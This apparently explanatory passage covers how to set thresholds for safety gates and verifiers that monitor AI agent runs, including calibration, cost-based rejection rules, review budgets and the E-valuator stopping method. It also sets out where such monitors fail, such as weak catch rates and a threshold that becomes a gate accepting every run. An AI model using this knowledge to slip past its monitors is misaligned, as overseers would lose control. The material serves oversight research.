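Saturated scores can also be badly calibrated. About two-thirds of Llama's scores on MATH put the probability that an answer was right at either 98% or more, or 2% or less. If those probabilities had been accurate, the AUROC would have been above 0.9 instead of 0.70. The scores are useful for ranking answers, but they need to be recalibrated before they can be read as probabilities.

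Two potential technical problems had little effect on AUROC. Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most likely tokens, but this limit changed AUROC by less than 0.0001. A crude search for tokens beginning with "no" matched 765 entries in Gemma's vocabulary, including "not" and "November", but stricter matching changed AUROC by at most about 0.001 across the six sets of answers.

### One threshold for two models

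Suh and colleagues first run their gate without letting it block anything and record its scores. They then pick the lowest threshold that would have interrupted no more than a chosen share of successful runs. This limits false blocks while catching as many failures as that limit allows, because lowering the threshold never catches fewer failures.

At a threshold of 0.78, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting, but it caught only 7 of the 24 steps it should have blocked. Qwen3.8-27B, at the same threshold, interrupted 9.4% to 25.0% of correct runs and caught 18 of the 24. The 95% intervals for the catch rates are roughly 15% to 49% and 55% to 88%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

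The difference between the two models may still be one of strictness, because a threshold of 0.78 might not mean the same thing for both. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each model so that both interrupted the same share of correct runs. Subtracting the published false-block rate from the published catch rate wouldn't give J, because false blocks are counted per run and catches per step.

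### When rejecting everything is the best decision

Suh and colleagues limit false blocks because they consider an interruption more costly than a wrong step, provided that other safeguards cover irreversible actions. If a developer can put numbers on these costs, the threshold follows from them. Let p be the probability that an action is bad, C_accept the cost of accepting a bad action, and C_block the cost of blocking a good one. Accepting has an expected cost of p × C_accept, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

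p > C_block / (C_block + C_accept)

If accepting a bad action is ten times as harmful as blocking a good one, the gate should reject any action with more than a 1/11 (about 9.1%) chance of being bad.

Suppose 40% of the code patches sent to a reviewer are bad. Before the reviewer looks at a patch, the odds that it is good are 60:40, or 1.5 to 1. Accepting it is worthwhile only if the odds are at least 10 to 1, so the reviewer needs evidence that is at least 10/1.5, or about 6.7, times as likely for a good patch as for a bad one. A reviewer who never has evidence that strong should reject every patch.

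Gate B's acceptances fall short of this. It accepts 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, so it is only 4.5 times as likely to accept a good patch as a bad one. The table gives the weighted error totals for 100 patches, counting each blocked good patch as 1 and each accepted bad patch as 10.

| Policy | Good patches blocked (of 60) | Bad patches accepted (of 40) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
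| Accept everything | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Follow Gate B | 6 | 8 | 86 |
| Reject everything | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Follow a gate that catches 90% and falsely blocks 10% | 6 | 4 | 46 |

Gate B has a J of 0.7, yet following its verdicts leads to greater losses than rejecting everything. A reviewer who had only Gate B's evidence and understood the losses from each type of error would rationally give the same answer every time, because the evidence is too weak to justify varying it. Measured by verdicts alone, that reviewer would have a J of 0.

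A tester can distinguish this from a collapsed gate by changing the stakes. If accepting a bad patch were only five times as harmful as blocking a good one, accepting a patch would require a ratio of only 3.3, and a reviewer with Gate B's evidence should start accepting some patches. A collapsed gate would have no basis for choosing which ones to accept, because its answer no longer depends on the case.

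Gate B can be useful where bad cases are rarer. At a base rate of 2%, following it is better than always accepting or always blocking if accepting a harmful action is between about 6 and 220 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. By the same reasoning, auto mode's first stage alone would be better than both stages together at that base rate if accepting a harmful action were more than about 38 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

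The rule requires calibrated probabilities, so scores from balanced training need the base-rate correction first. Gate D, for example, ranks actions perfectly, scoring harmless ones at 0.10 and harmful ones at 0.30. But both scores are above the 10:1 rule's threshold of 1/11, so applying the rule to the raw scores would reject all 1,000 actions.

C_block also depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person then reviews the patch, C_block is a few minutes of their time, but if the patch is discarded, C_block is all the work that went into the patch.

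### Reviewing a fixed number of cases

When costs are hard to estimate, a team may know only how many cases it can review. It can then review the most suspicious ones without calibrating the scores. Gulati and Wunder give a formula for the share of unreviewed answers that are wrong:

remaining error rate = base rate × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − share reviewed)

Of Gemma's GSM8K answers, 6.1% were wrong. Using the judge's token probabilities to choose 5% of the answers for review caught 26.3% of the errors and left an error rate of 4.7% among the unreviewed answers. Using a probe trained on the model's internal activations caught 48.7% and left 3.3%. Choosing at random would have left the rate at 6.1% on average.

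AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at one budget, because Gulati and Wunder prove that

average catch rate over all budgets = base rate / 2 + (1 − base rate) × AUROC

On Qwen's GSM8K answers, the judge's AUROC was slightly higher than the probe's (0.873 against 0.858), though the difference could be due to chance. But at a 5% budget, the probe caught more errors than the judge (40.2% against 30.8%).

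The probe needs thousands of labelled answers and doesn't transfer reliably. When the researchers trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six comparisons, and the judge's token probabilities did better in five of them. The models' numerical precision and answer-length limits also differed between the two sets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

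### Guaranteeing a false-block rate

Suh and colleagues' threshold keeps the rate of false blocks within a limit on their calibration runs, but the rate could be higher on later runs by chance. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin for this. Its method monitors an agent's run step by step, using scores from any existing verifier, and stops the run if it seems likely to fail. The method needs a set of past runs with known outcomes, which it splits into two parts.

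The first part teaches the method how to interpret the verifier's scores. At each step, a simple statistical model uses all the scores so far to estimate the probability of success, g. If π is the share of successful runs in the calibration data, the evidence for failure is

likelihood ratio = (1 − g) / g × π / (1 − π)

The second factor removes the effect of the base rate.

The second part of the method sets the threshold using the highest ratio that each successful run reached at any step, because a single crossing is enough to stop a run. It sorts these values and chooses a threshold high enough to allow for sampling error. With 200 successful runs, a 5% limit on false blocks and 95% confidence, the threshold would stop 4 of the 200 runs, or 2%, whereas a threshold without this margin would stop 10.

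The guarantee requires correct outcome labels and future successful runs that resemble the calibration ones, so a new agent or a different kind of task needs new calibration data. It holds even if the scores are inaccurate or the statistical model is wrong. It applies to runs on average, so the false-block rate could be much higher on one kind of task.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of questions and mathematics problems, and its false-block rate stayed within the limit on all of them. These are the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with the limit set at 40%:

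| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the verifier's stated chance of success falls below 40% | 84% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Same scores, with a guaranteed threshold | 36% | 12% | 0.24 |
| *E-valuator* | 78% | 31% | 0.47 |

The first two rows use the same scores with different thresholds. The guarantee made the verifier much more lenient but left J unchanged. The improvement in the third row came from combining scores from successive steps, which separated failing runs from successful ones better than the lowest single score did.

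Calibrating the verifier's probabilities was not enough to control false blocks. If 30% of runs succeed and a calibrated verifier gives every run a 30% chance of success, a rule that stops runs below 40% will stop them all, including those that would have succeeded.

A guaranteed limit on the false-block rate also does not guarantee a useful catch rate. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a rule that never stops a run has no false alarms, and that no threshold can beat random guessing if the scores look the same for successful and failing runs. With uninformative scores and a 5% limit on false blocks, their method would stop at most about 5% of failing runs, yet the guarantee would hold. At that limit and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 successful runs for calibration. With fewer, it sets the threshold to infinity and becomes a constant gate that accepts every run.

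A developer can instead guarantee a limit on the false-accept rate, which usually matters more for a safety gate. The 59 labelled runs must then be bad ones, which are harder to find, and the gate could meet the guarantee by rejecting everything.
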